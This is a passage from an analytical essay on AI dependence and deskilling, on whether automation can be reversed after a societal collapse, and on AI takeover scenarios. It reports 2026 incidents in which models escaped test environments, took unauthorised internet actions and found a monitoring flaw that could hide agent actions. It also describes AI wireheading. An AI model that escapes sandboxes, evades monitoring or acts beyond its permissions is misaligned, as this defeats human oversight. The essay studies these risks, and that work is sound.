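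The result follows almost directly from its assumptions. Banerjee and Singh say that this irreversibility "is not absolute". People could take the task back if their skills improved, AI became riskier or new regulations restricted it. Banerjee and Singh also assume that there is no switching cost, but a real one would usually make it harder to go back.

A collapse would change nearly everything the model holds fixed. If scarce electricity and spare parts raised the AI's cost to $500 a day, and jobless people would work for $30, the comparison would become $590 for the AI and $50 for a person. Cuban farmers went back to oxen for much the same reason. But some changes would favour AI. There might be no regulator left to require a doctor to check the AI's diagnosis, and people couldn't replace the AI at any wage if nobody remembered how to do the job.

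Losing customers would give someone who already has a model no reason to stop running it, because they have already paid for it. The loss would raise the training cost per deployment. Banerjee and Singh divide the cost of training a model among its deployments, so a $100 million model costs $100 for each of a million deployments, or $10,000 for each of ten thousand.

### Six cases

The effect of a collapse on human control depends mainly on how much control people had before it and on whether the AI needs people. In the table, people have nominal control if they have the right to stop the AI but lack the skills to manage without it or cannot bear the losses from stopping it. They have lost control if they could not stop or correct it no matter what losses they accepted.

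| Control before the collapse | AI that needs human upkeep | AI that needs no human upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The AI stops, perhaps after running unsupervised for a while. People lose a useful machine. | The AI keeps running. People keep control only if the institutions that supervise it survive. |
| Nominal | The AI stops. Decisions return to people who may not be able to make them well. | The AI keeps running, and people probably lose even nominal control. |
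| Lost | The AI stops. The survivors make their own decisions again. | The AI keeps running, and people are weaker than before. |

Most of today's AI systems are under working human control and depend on human upkeep. In a collapse, the danger comes after a system loses its supervisors and before it stops working. That period would probably last days for a data centre, but it could be much longer for an automated weapon with its own power supply. Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack, survived the country's break-up better than many of the sensors and staff that supported it.

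**If control works and the AI needs no upkeep**, the outcome could be the best of the six cases or one of the worst. Obedient AI could keep the water supply and hospitals running, and might even prevent the collapse. But people would still need some way to give it orders. Suppose a shutdown requires any three of five officials, as a safeguard against misuse. If each official is available 95% of the time, three can nearly always be found. If a collapse cuts that to 30%, the chance of finding three falls to about 16%. A simpler rule that requires only one password would survive the collapse better, but a warlord who found the password could take over the AI.

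If people control AI only in name and the AI needs upkeep, a collapse would force the shutdown they had been afraid to order. They had been afraid because they depended on the AI's work, and they would still need that work done. If AI had planned a city's food deliveries, someone would have to start planning them by hand that week. Control also would not return to everybody equally. An army with generators and a few working servers might be the only group that still had AI, and it would have little reason to share.

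If humans have only nominal control of an AI that needs no upkeep, the AI could become more powerful after a collapse without doing anything. Before the collapse, a determined government could in principle have accepted the consequences of shutting it down. Afterwards that government might not exist, and its successors might not know where the machines were.

A collapse could do the most to restore human control if people had lost control of an AI that still needed human upkeep. It would stop the maintenance, as would a general strike that people had been unable to organise. Individual technicians might have kept repairing the machines because they needed the wages and because refusing alone would have changed nothing. But the AI might not depend on technicians for long. If it pursued long-term goals, it would have a strong reason to prevent a collapse and to learn to do without them. Survivors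 could also rebuild the same kind of AI later and lose control again.

If people have already lost control to an AI that needs no human upkeep, a collapse takes away whatever bargaining power they had left. The exception is a disaster that also destroys the AI's machines. It would have to damage them more than it damaged human society, and many disasters would harm society more, since machines don't need food.

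Which of the two columns a system belongs in depends on how long the collapse lasts. A system that could run for ten years without repairs would outlast a two-year collapse but would stop early in a century-long one.

### How much skill people lose when machines take over

Returning decisions to people is worth much less if nobody can carry them out. In several kinds of work, researchers have measured deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over. The evidence suggests that some loss is real, but the people studied still did part of the job.

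The best-known recent study took place at four endoscopy centres in Poland, which introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. That is a fall of about a fifth, or six percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 10.5).

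This was an observational comparison, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would continue, or how quickly the doctors would recover their skill if the AI disappeared.

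The evidence from pilots is more mixed. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing when an instrument had failed.

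Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This suggests that manual skills fade without practice. But the study compared different groups of pilots at one time, so it didn't directly measure decline in any pilot.

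In a school experiment in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower on exams without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. These students had failed to learn a new skill rather than lost an old one, but over a generation the effect on a society could be much the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in training for work that they think AI will soon do, so some skills could start to disappear before AI can do the work.

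Dahmani and Bohbot found that drivers who used satellite navigation more over three years had a steeper decline in spatial memory. The correlation was strong (−0.68), but they retested only 13 people.

None of these studies shows what happens when people stop doing a job entirely for decades. For that, researchers have to rely on models.

### A model in which skill hardly ever returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how human skill changes as people hand tasks to AI. H is average skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. The two equations are

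change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first half of the skill equation describes learning, and the second half describes forgetting. People learn at a rate set by α, but only on the tasks they still do, and they learn faster when they already have some skill. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, allows somebody with no skill to learn a little. People forget at a rate set by β.

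In the delegation equation, K is the AI's ability. People delegate more when K exceeds their own skill, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy one another, and δ sets how strongly they do so.

As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people keep all their skill and delegate nothing. In the other, they delegate everything and have no skill left. Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with some random variation, and found that average skill fell steeply when K was around 0.85:

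| AI ability (K) | Average human skill (H) |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Better AI gives people more reason to delegate, so they practise less, which widens the gap between them and the AI. This has been called the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey.

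People in this model keep more skill when the AI sometimes fails. With K at 0.9, skill settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it fails a quarter of the time. In a version where the AI fails 5% of the time, making people do a fifth of their tasks without it raises skill from 0.159 to 0.305. People in a country with frequent power cuts might therefore enter a collapse with more useful skills than people in a country where the AI had always worked.

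Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The evidence for the rates is also weak. They turn the correlation from the navigation study into a 30% loss of skill, although a correlation does not show how large a loss is. They also report that 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks, and treat this as a 38% fall in average skill. If the pass mark was high, a much smaller decline in every pilot's skill could have caused 38% to fail. The study they cite for the figure was about what pilots think about while automation flies the plane.

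Their broadest test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fits the scores well for a model with only three parameters. But many other things changed in schools over those years, and a gradual fall in test scores can't show whether skill collapses at a threshold.

### Checking the claim of near-permanent loss

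Park and colleagues' most important claim for the aftermath of a collapse is that lost skill would hardly ever return. They say that if people had lost all their skill and all the AI disappeared, they would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of it. They conclude that a society that had delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With no AI, D is zero, so the forgetting term disappears and

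change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving this for the time it takes H to rise from 0 to 0.5 gives

time = ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, people would regain half their skill in about 4.6/α time units. Park and colleagues use an α of 0.05, which gives about 92 time units.

The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which assumes that people keep learning at their starting rate. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill grows, from 0.0005 per time unit at zero skill to about 0.005 at a tenth of full skill.

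The gap between the two formulas is largest when ε is small:

| ε | Time units to regain half, from the equation | 1/(αε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 20,000 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues report recovery times of 28.0 units for an ε of 0.25 and 77.8 for an ε of 0.01. These are close to what the equation gives for people who start with 1% of full skill instead of none, and they contradict the figure of 2,000.

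Park and colleagues don't say how long a unit is, so 92 units can't be converted into years. But their model can still be used to compare how long people take to lose a skill and to regain it. With the baseline β of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 154 units to fall from full skill to 1%. Without AI, they would then need about 78 units to get back to half and 121 to get back to 90%. If losing the skill had taken a decade, regaining half would take about five years and regaining 90% about eight. These times are far shorter than centuries, though they depend on the values of α and β, which Park and colleagues chose rather than measured.

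The model does support a weaker claim. In the model, the loss of skill lasts because people keep using the AI. While the AI is available, people with no skill have every reason to keep delegating to it, so they never get the practice they need to improve. A collapse that stopped the AI would end that delegation.

The model also leaves out learning from teachers and books, although simulated people do copy each other's willingness to delegate. If 5% of surgeons kept all their skill and the rest lost theirs, average skill would be 0.05, the same as if every surgeon had kept a twentieth. In reality, surgeons would recover much faster in the first case, because the skilled 5% could teach the others. Park and colleagues intend ε to cover education in a general way, and suggest that training programmes and apprenticeships could keep ε above about 0.1.

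In other respects the model is too optimistic about a collapse, because it assumes that people have the time, food and equipment to practise. A trainee surgeon needs instruments, anaesthetics and a hospital with electricity, and in a hungry country she might have to farm instead. Even with money and a working state, the American government took about eight years to relearn how to make Fogbank. Lost skills seem likely to delay a recovery by years or decades, but there is little reason to expect the loss to be permanent. The delay could still kill many people, because a city needs clean water within days.

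### When the AI stops first

In three of the six cases above, AI stops because society has collapsed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes the reverse, in which society collapses because AI stops, in a scenario called "The TAI Stops Working". TAI is transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people can. In the scenario, it has taken over the important decisions and runs a fully automated economy, and people can no longer understand the technology. The AI stops after it has replaced the machines people could operate with factories and computers that only it can run.

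Growiec and Prettner suggest two reasons why the AI might stop working. It might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything useful, which researchers call wireheading. Or it might switch itself off because it expects its future to be worse, by the standard of its own goals, than not existing. People would then have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps starting from primitive technology and amid widespread violence. Humanity's survival would depend on the state of the world when the AI stopped.

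Their model of the economy helps to explain why the fall could be so deep. Output depends on hardware, which does the physical work, and on software, which here includes human thinking:

software = A × (h × N + the computers' contribution)

where A is the level of technology, h is average human skill and N is the number of people. If computers contributed 99 times as much as people did, stopping the AI would remove 99% of the total. Having plenty of machines would not make up for this, because Growiec and Prettner assume that hardware and software are complements, so more of one is of limited use without the other.

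If A, h and N were unchanged and people could use the machines, the equation implies that output would fall to roughly what people could have produced if the AI had never existed. They would be poor compared with the day before the collapse, but could still have an industrial economy. After a long period of full automation, however, average skill would be lower, people would not understand much of the technology, and the population might have grown to a size that only AI-run farms could feed.

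The timing of the failure therefore matters a lot. Growiec and Prettner note that if the AI stopped immediately, before doing any harm, it would not count as a takeover. If automation replaced a workforce spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and the AI stopped 10 years later, three-quarters of those workers would still be under 65. After 30 years a quarter would be, and after 40 years none. Some of the retired could still teach, but they would be out of practice, and the machines they had learned on might no longer exist.

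Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities grow so much faster than people's. The scenario is consistent with this if "irreversible" means that people could not end the takeover themselves, since it could still end if the AI failed. People could thus regain control even from AI that needed no human upkeep, which is an exception to the right-hand column of the table, but they would regain it when they were least prepared.

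The failure would probably be worldwide too. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to end up dominating the others, because software costs nothing to copy and a lead in intelligence tends to grow. If that system stopped, no country would have a working economy left to help the others. If several independent systems ran different parts of the world and one failed, the others might still be able to help, provided they or the people controlling them chose to.

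## Whether a collapse could be preferable to lasting loss of control, and what else keeps automation reversible

A collapse that people eventually recover from could be less bad than permanently losing control of AI. This is a poor reason to cause one, because many people would certainly die and AI would probably return. There are safer ways to keep automation reversible, and in 2026 two leading AI companies showed that they could still choose to halt some of their own work.

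### Why a collapse might be the lesser evil

The argument depends on what makes a catastrophe "existential". Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions depend on what is still possible afterwards, and neither sets a minimum number of deaths. A collapse that kills billions is therefore not existential if the survivors' descendants recover, but it might be existential for people to permanently lose influence over their own future, even if they remain healthy and prosperous.

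The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), between peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could still have descendants for a very long time. If humanity could last another million years and recovery from a collapse took a thousand, the collapse would disrupt 0.1% of that time, whereas a permanent loss of control would affect all of it.

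How bad the loss of control would be depends on what people lose. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as permanent disempowerment only if humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way to regain it. They accept that calling this existential involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and whose. Most people alive today have almost no influence over civilisation's direction, and many would rather be comfortable under AI rule than starve in a collapse. The argument for preferring a collapse is therefore more persuasive to someone who cares mainly about future generations than to someone who prioritises people already alive.

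Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, has applied similar reasoning to policy. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. After critics accused him of advocating nuclear strikes, he said he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares again argue for a treaty enforced by its members, with military strikes as a last resort, even against a nuclear power.

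Yudkowsky accepts a risk of catastrophe to enforce a ban, but this is different from wanting the catastrophe. He is trying to avoid extinction, and someone could agree that a risk of war is better than extinction and still prefer a comfortable life without control to a collapse.

OpenAI's leaders also consider permanent loss of control a very bad outcome. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). But they are comparing loss of control with a world that has no superintelligence and keeps its hospitals and food supply, so their statement does not support preferring a collapse.

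### The anti-technology tradition

A small radical tradition goes further and treats breakdown as the only way to reverse technological change. The political theorist Sean Fleming traces its ideas in *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021), a study of Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people. Kaczynski drew heavily on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who rejected violence. Adherents argue that modern technology forms a single system, so people cannot keep its medicine and discard its surveillance. They also argue that reforms do not last, because technology keeps advancing and people come to depend on each new device. They conclude that only the breakdown of the whole system can restore freedom, and that an early breakdown would do less harm than a later one.

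Cuba's farmers replaced tractors with oxen while the country kept its hospitals, which is a counterexample to the claim that people can't give up one part of modern technology and keep the rest. The tradition also conflicts with the argument about humanity's potential, which requires civilisation to recover from a collapse. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions make a collapse less bad if civilisation recovers, but for Kaczynski, the recovery of industrial society would mean that the breakdown had failed.

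### Certain deaths and an uncertain second chance

The deaths a collapse would cause are the most certain part of the comparison. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that nitrogen fertiliser made in factories fed about 48% of the world's population. That share of today's population of more than 8 billion is roughly 4 billion people. People could save some food by eating less meat and wasting less, so losing the factories alone would not kill all 4 billion. But a general collapse would also stop the lorries, water pumps and hospitals.

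Nobody today faces a choice between a certain collapse and a certain loss of control. If civilisation continues, it has some chance q of losing control permanently. If it collapses, it has a chance r of recovering with people still in charge, and then a chance q₂ of losing control when it builds AI again. Count a future that people control as 1 and any other as 0, and ignore the deaths. A collapse is then better only if

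r(1 − q₂) > 1 − q

If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, a collapse is never better, and it is equally good only if recovery is certain. The table shows how much safer the second attempt would have to be.

| Chance of losing control without a collapse | q₂ must be below, if the chance of recovery is 90% | q₂ must be below, if the chance of recovery is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | impossible |
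| 30% | 22% | impossible |
| 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 90% | 89% | 86% |

"Impossible" means that a collapse would be no better even if the second attempt carried no risk. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10% would therefore need to be more than 90% sure of recovery before a collapse could be better. MacAskill's intuitive estimates of the chance of recovery are close to that level.

AI seems likely to return after a collapse. If it never did, q₂ would be zero and the calculation would be more favourable to a collapse. A long delay might make the survivors more careful, but they might also lose most of what present-day researchers know about making AI safe, since the subject is young and has few specialists. Poor states with enemies nearby seem unlikely to spend more on safety than rich ones do.

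The argument that a collapse could be preferable is much stronger if the chance of losing control is high. If people had already lost control for good, any chance of regaining it might seem worth taking. But it would be very hard to know that the loss was permanent, just as it is with a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation and dependence do not by themselves amount to permanent disempowerment.

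### Who would be in charge afterwards

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered. The chance r in the calculation should therefore leave out recoveries under a dictator nobody could ever remove, or under AI that survived the collapse. This makes r lower than the usual estimates of recovery.

A collapse could make such an outcome more likely because an army with its own generators and food would lose less than everyone else. The near-permanent institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would start with uncontested world power, and rival states are now an obstacle to that. If a collapse ruined all but one of those states, the survivor would face much less opposition.

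The society that rebuilt might also have worse values. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery depended on particular campaigns and might easily not have happened. If he is right, a society that industrialised again might keep slaves. But some collapses may have made ordinary people freer. The political scientist James C. Scott argues in *Against the Grain* (2017) that people who left failing early states often escaped taxes, forced labour and crowd diseases. Many of them could feed themselves by farming, herding or foraging. Most residents of modern cities can't, so they would be more likely to depend on whoever controlled the food.

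### Why "less bad" does not mean "permitted"

Judging one disaster less bad than another does not give anyone the right to cause it. A person who caused a collapse would kill people who had not agreed to the risk, to prevent a harm that might never have happened. Many moral traditions treat killing as worse than failing to prevent a death. Even someone who cares only about consequences should doubt a plan whose harms are nearly certain and whose benefits depend on guesses about the distant future.

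This gets worse when several groups judge independently. Suppose 20 groups were able to cause a collapse, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one group would reach that conclusion would be 64%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on the most mistaken group. Ord warns in *The Precipice* against taking irreversible actions unilaterally. The philosopher Peter Singer has warned that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern could make almost any act seem justified.

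A collapse could also cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent, by destroying the courts, regulators and engineering teams through which people still control most AI systems.

### Fallbacks and manual skills

Organisations can make a technology easier to give up by keeping a fallback, a way to do the same work without it. In March 2019, ransomware disabled thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Workers ran many of the plants by hand, using paper records, and the BBC reported that some retired employees came back to help. The division that shapes aluminium into parts fell to about half its usual output at first, while other divisions did better. The company survived without paying the ransom, but the attack cost it tens of millions of pounds. The fallback worked partly because people who remembered the old methods were still alive and willing to return,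 which might not have been true thirty years later.

The US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the sun and stars once satellite navigation was reliable. It began to bring the subject back in 2011, and the Naval Academy did so in 2015, because an enemy could jam or attack GPS. The revival was easier because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

Celestial navigation is only a partial fallback. A competent navigator can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is good enough in mid-ocean but useless in a narrow channel. It also needs a clear sky, and it can't replace GPS for guiding missiles.

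There is little public evidence of how well officers learned it, but the Navy has found weaknesses in another basic skill, ship handling. After two fatal collisions in 2017, it tested 164 junior officers in simulators. According to Defense News, 27 passed without concerns, 108 had some shortcomings and 29 had serious ones. All of them had already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge, so a qualification is weak evidence that someone can still do the job.

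Regular practice should help. In Park and colleagues' model, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubled their skill. But practice takes time away from other work, and a fallback costs money every year while it appears to do nothing. The American government switched off Loran-C, its older network of radio navigation stations, in 2010 to save money. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, subject to funding, but the deadline passed without one.

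### Exit plans

A company can depend on a supplier as heavily as on a machine. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any computing service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or harming its customers. Its exit plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its services and data to another supplier or back in-house. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

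It is too early to know whether these plans would work. An earlier British case shows how difficult it can be to leave a supplier. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts from the computer system of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The data moved successfully, but the new system failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December, and regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. The bank had spent years preparing and could choose the date, which would not be possible if a supplier failed suddenly.

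The European rule also does not require a firm to be able to operate without the technology. A bank could comply by replacing one company's AI with another's. This protects it from a supplier's bankruptcy, but not from a flaw that all the suppliers share, or from a decision that banks should stop using AI for a certain task. The other suppliers might also lack the capacity to take on hundreds of banks if they all left one cloud company in the same week.

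### Withdrawing a technology in stages

Staged withdrawal gives people time to build substitutes. Governments used it to phase out CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to freeze consumption and then halve it, and later amendments required a full phase-out. Rich countries had to finish by 1996, with a few exemptions, while poorer ones had until 2010 and received money to help. People could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out. Each stage made the next easier by giving chemical companies a larger market for substitutes.

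The Montreal Protocol cut global production of the chemicals it covers by around 99%. Enforcement was easier than it would be for AI. When somebody in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell again after they published their findings. An AI model running on a private server leaves no such trace. CFCs also had affordable substitutes, whereas a firm that gave up AI might have to hire and train a whole department.

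A gradual withdrawal of AI could start with one function in one region. If a health service went back to human scheduling in two of its 40 districts, it could measure the delays and restore the AI if patients came to harm. It would also learn how many schedulers it needed to train before extending the change.

### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies can still choose to stop developing new models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment. Anthropic then temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company had previously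 said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found flaws that let them reach the live internet, which the company says it fixed. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither group had verified OpenAI's repairs.

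In the September pause, OpenAI stopped and later resumed both training and internal inference, meaning its own use of its frontier models, and it said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Of these cases, this came closest to withdrawing a system that people were already using, though the users were the company's own staff and knew it would probably come back.

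On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next frontier model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay was still in force in early December.

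Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and it attributes the shorter period to competitive pressure.

The pauses were short, and competition makes longer ones harder. According to Infobae, Altman and Brockman say the September pause put their company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that such decisions are difficult when a company doesn't know whether its rivals apply similar standards. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two such delays would use up a three-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", though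 he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Outsiders also find it hard to check a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining begins. But it accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the companies could check future pauses better if they can see the schedules and publish what they find.

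### Why deployed systems are harder to withdraw

If Anthropic starts a training run in January instead of November, nobody loses a tool they rely on, because the new model has no users yet. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the availability of the company's existing models. Anthropic did suspend the general release of some new frontier models, but it had released others on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out. The pauses are good evidence that a company can hold back its next model for some weeks, but they provide very little evidence about whether a hospital or a tax office could give up the model it already uses.

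Withdrawing an AI model can be hard even when a replacement is ready. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, some because they had grown attached to the old model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A company also can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, because people who have copies can keep running them.

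The best test so far of withdrawing AI from the public took place in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half over two working days and then recovered. More people also began using tools to get around internet blocks. A later version of the research, with over 36,000 programmers from Italy and other European countries, had more mixed results. Experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

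Italy's economy coped easily, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Few organisations could have already replaced staff with it, and programmers still remembered how to write code without it.
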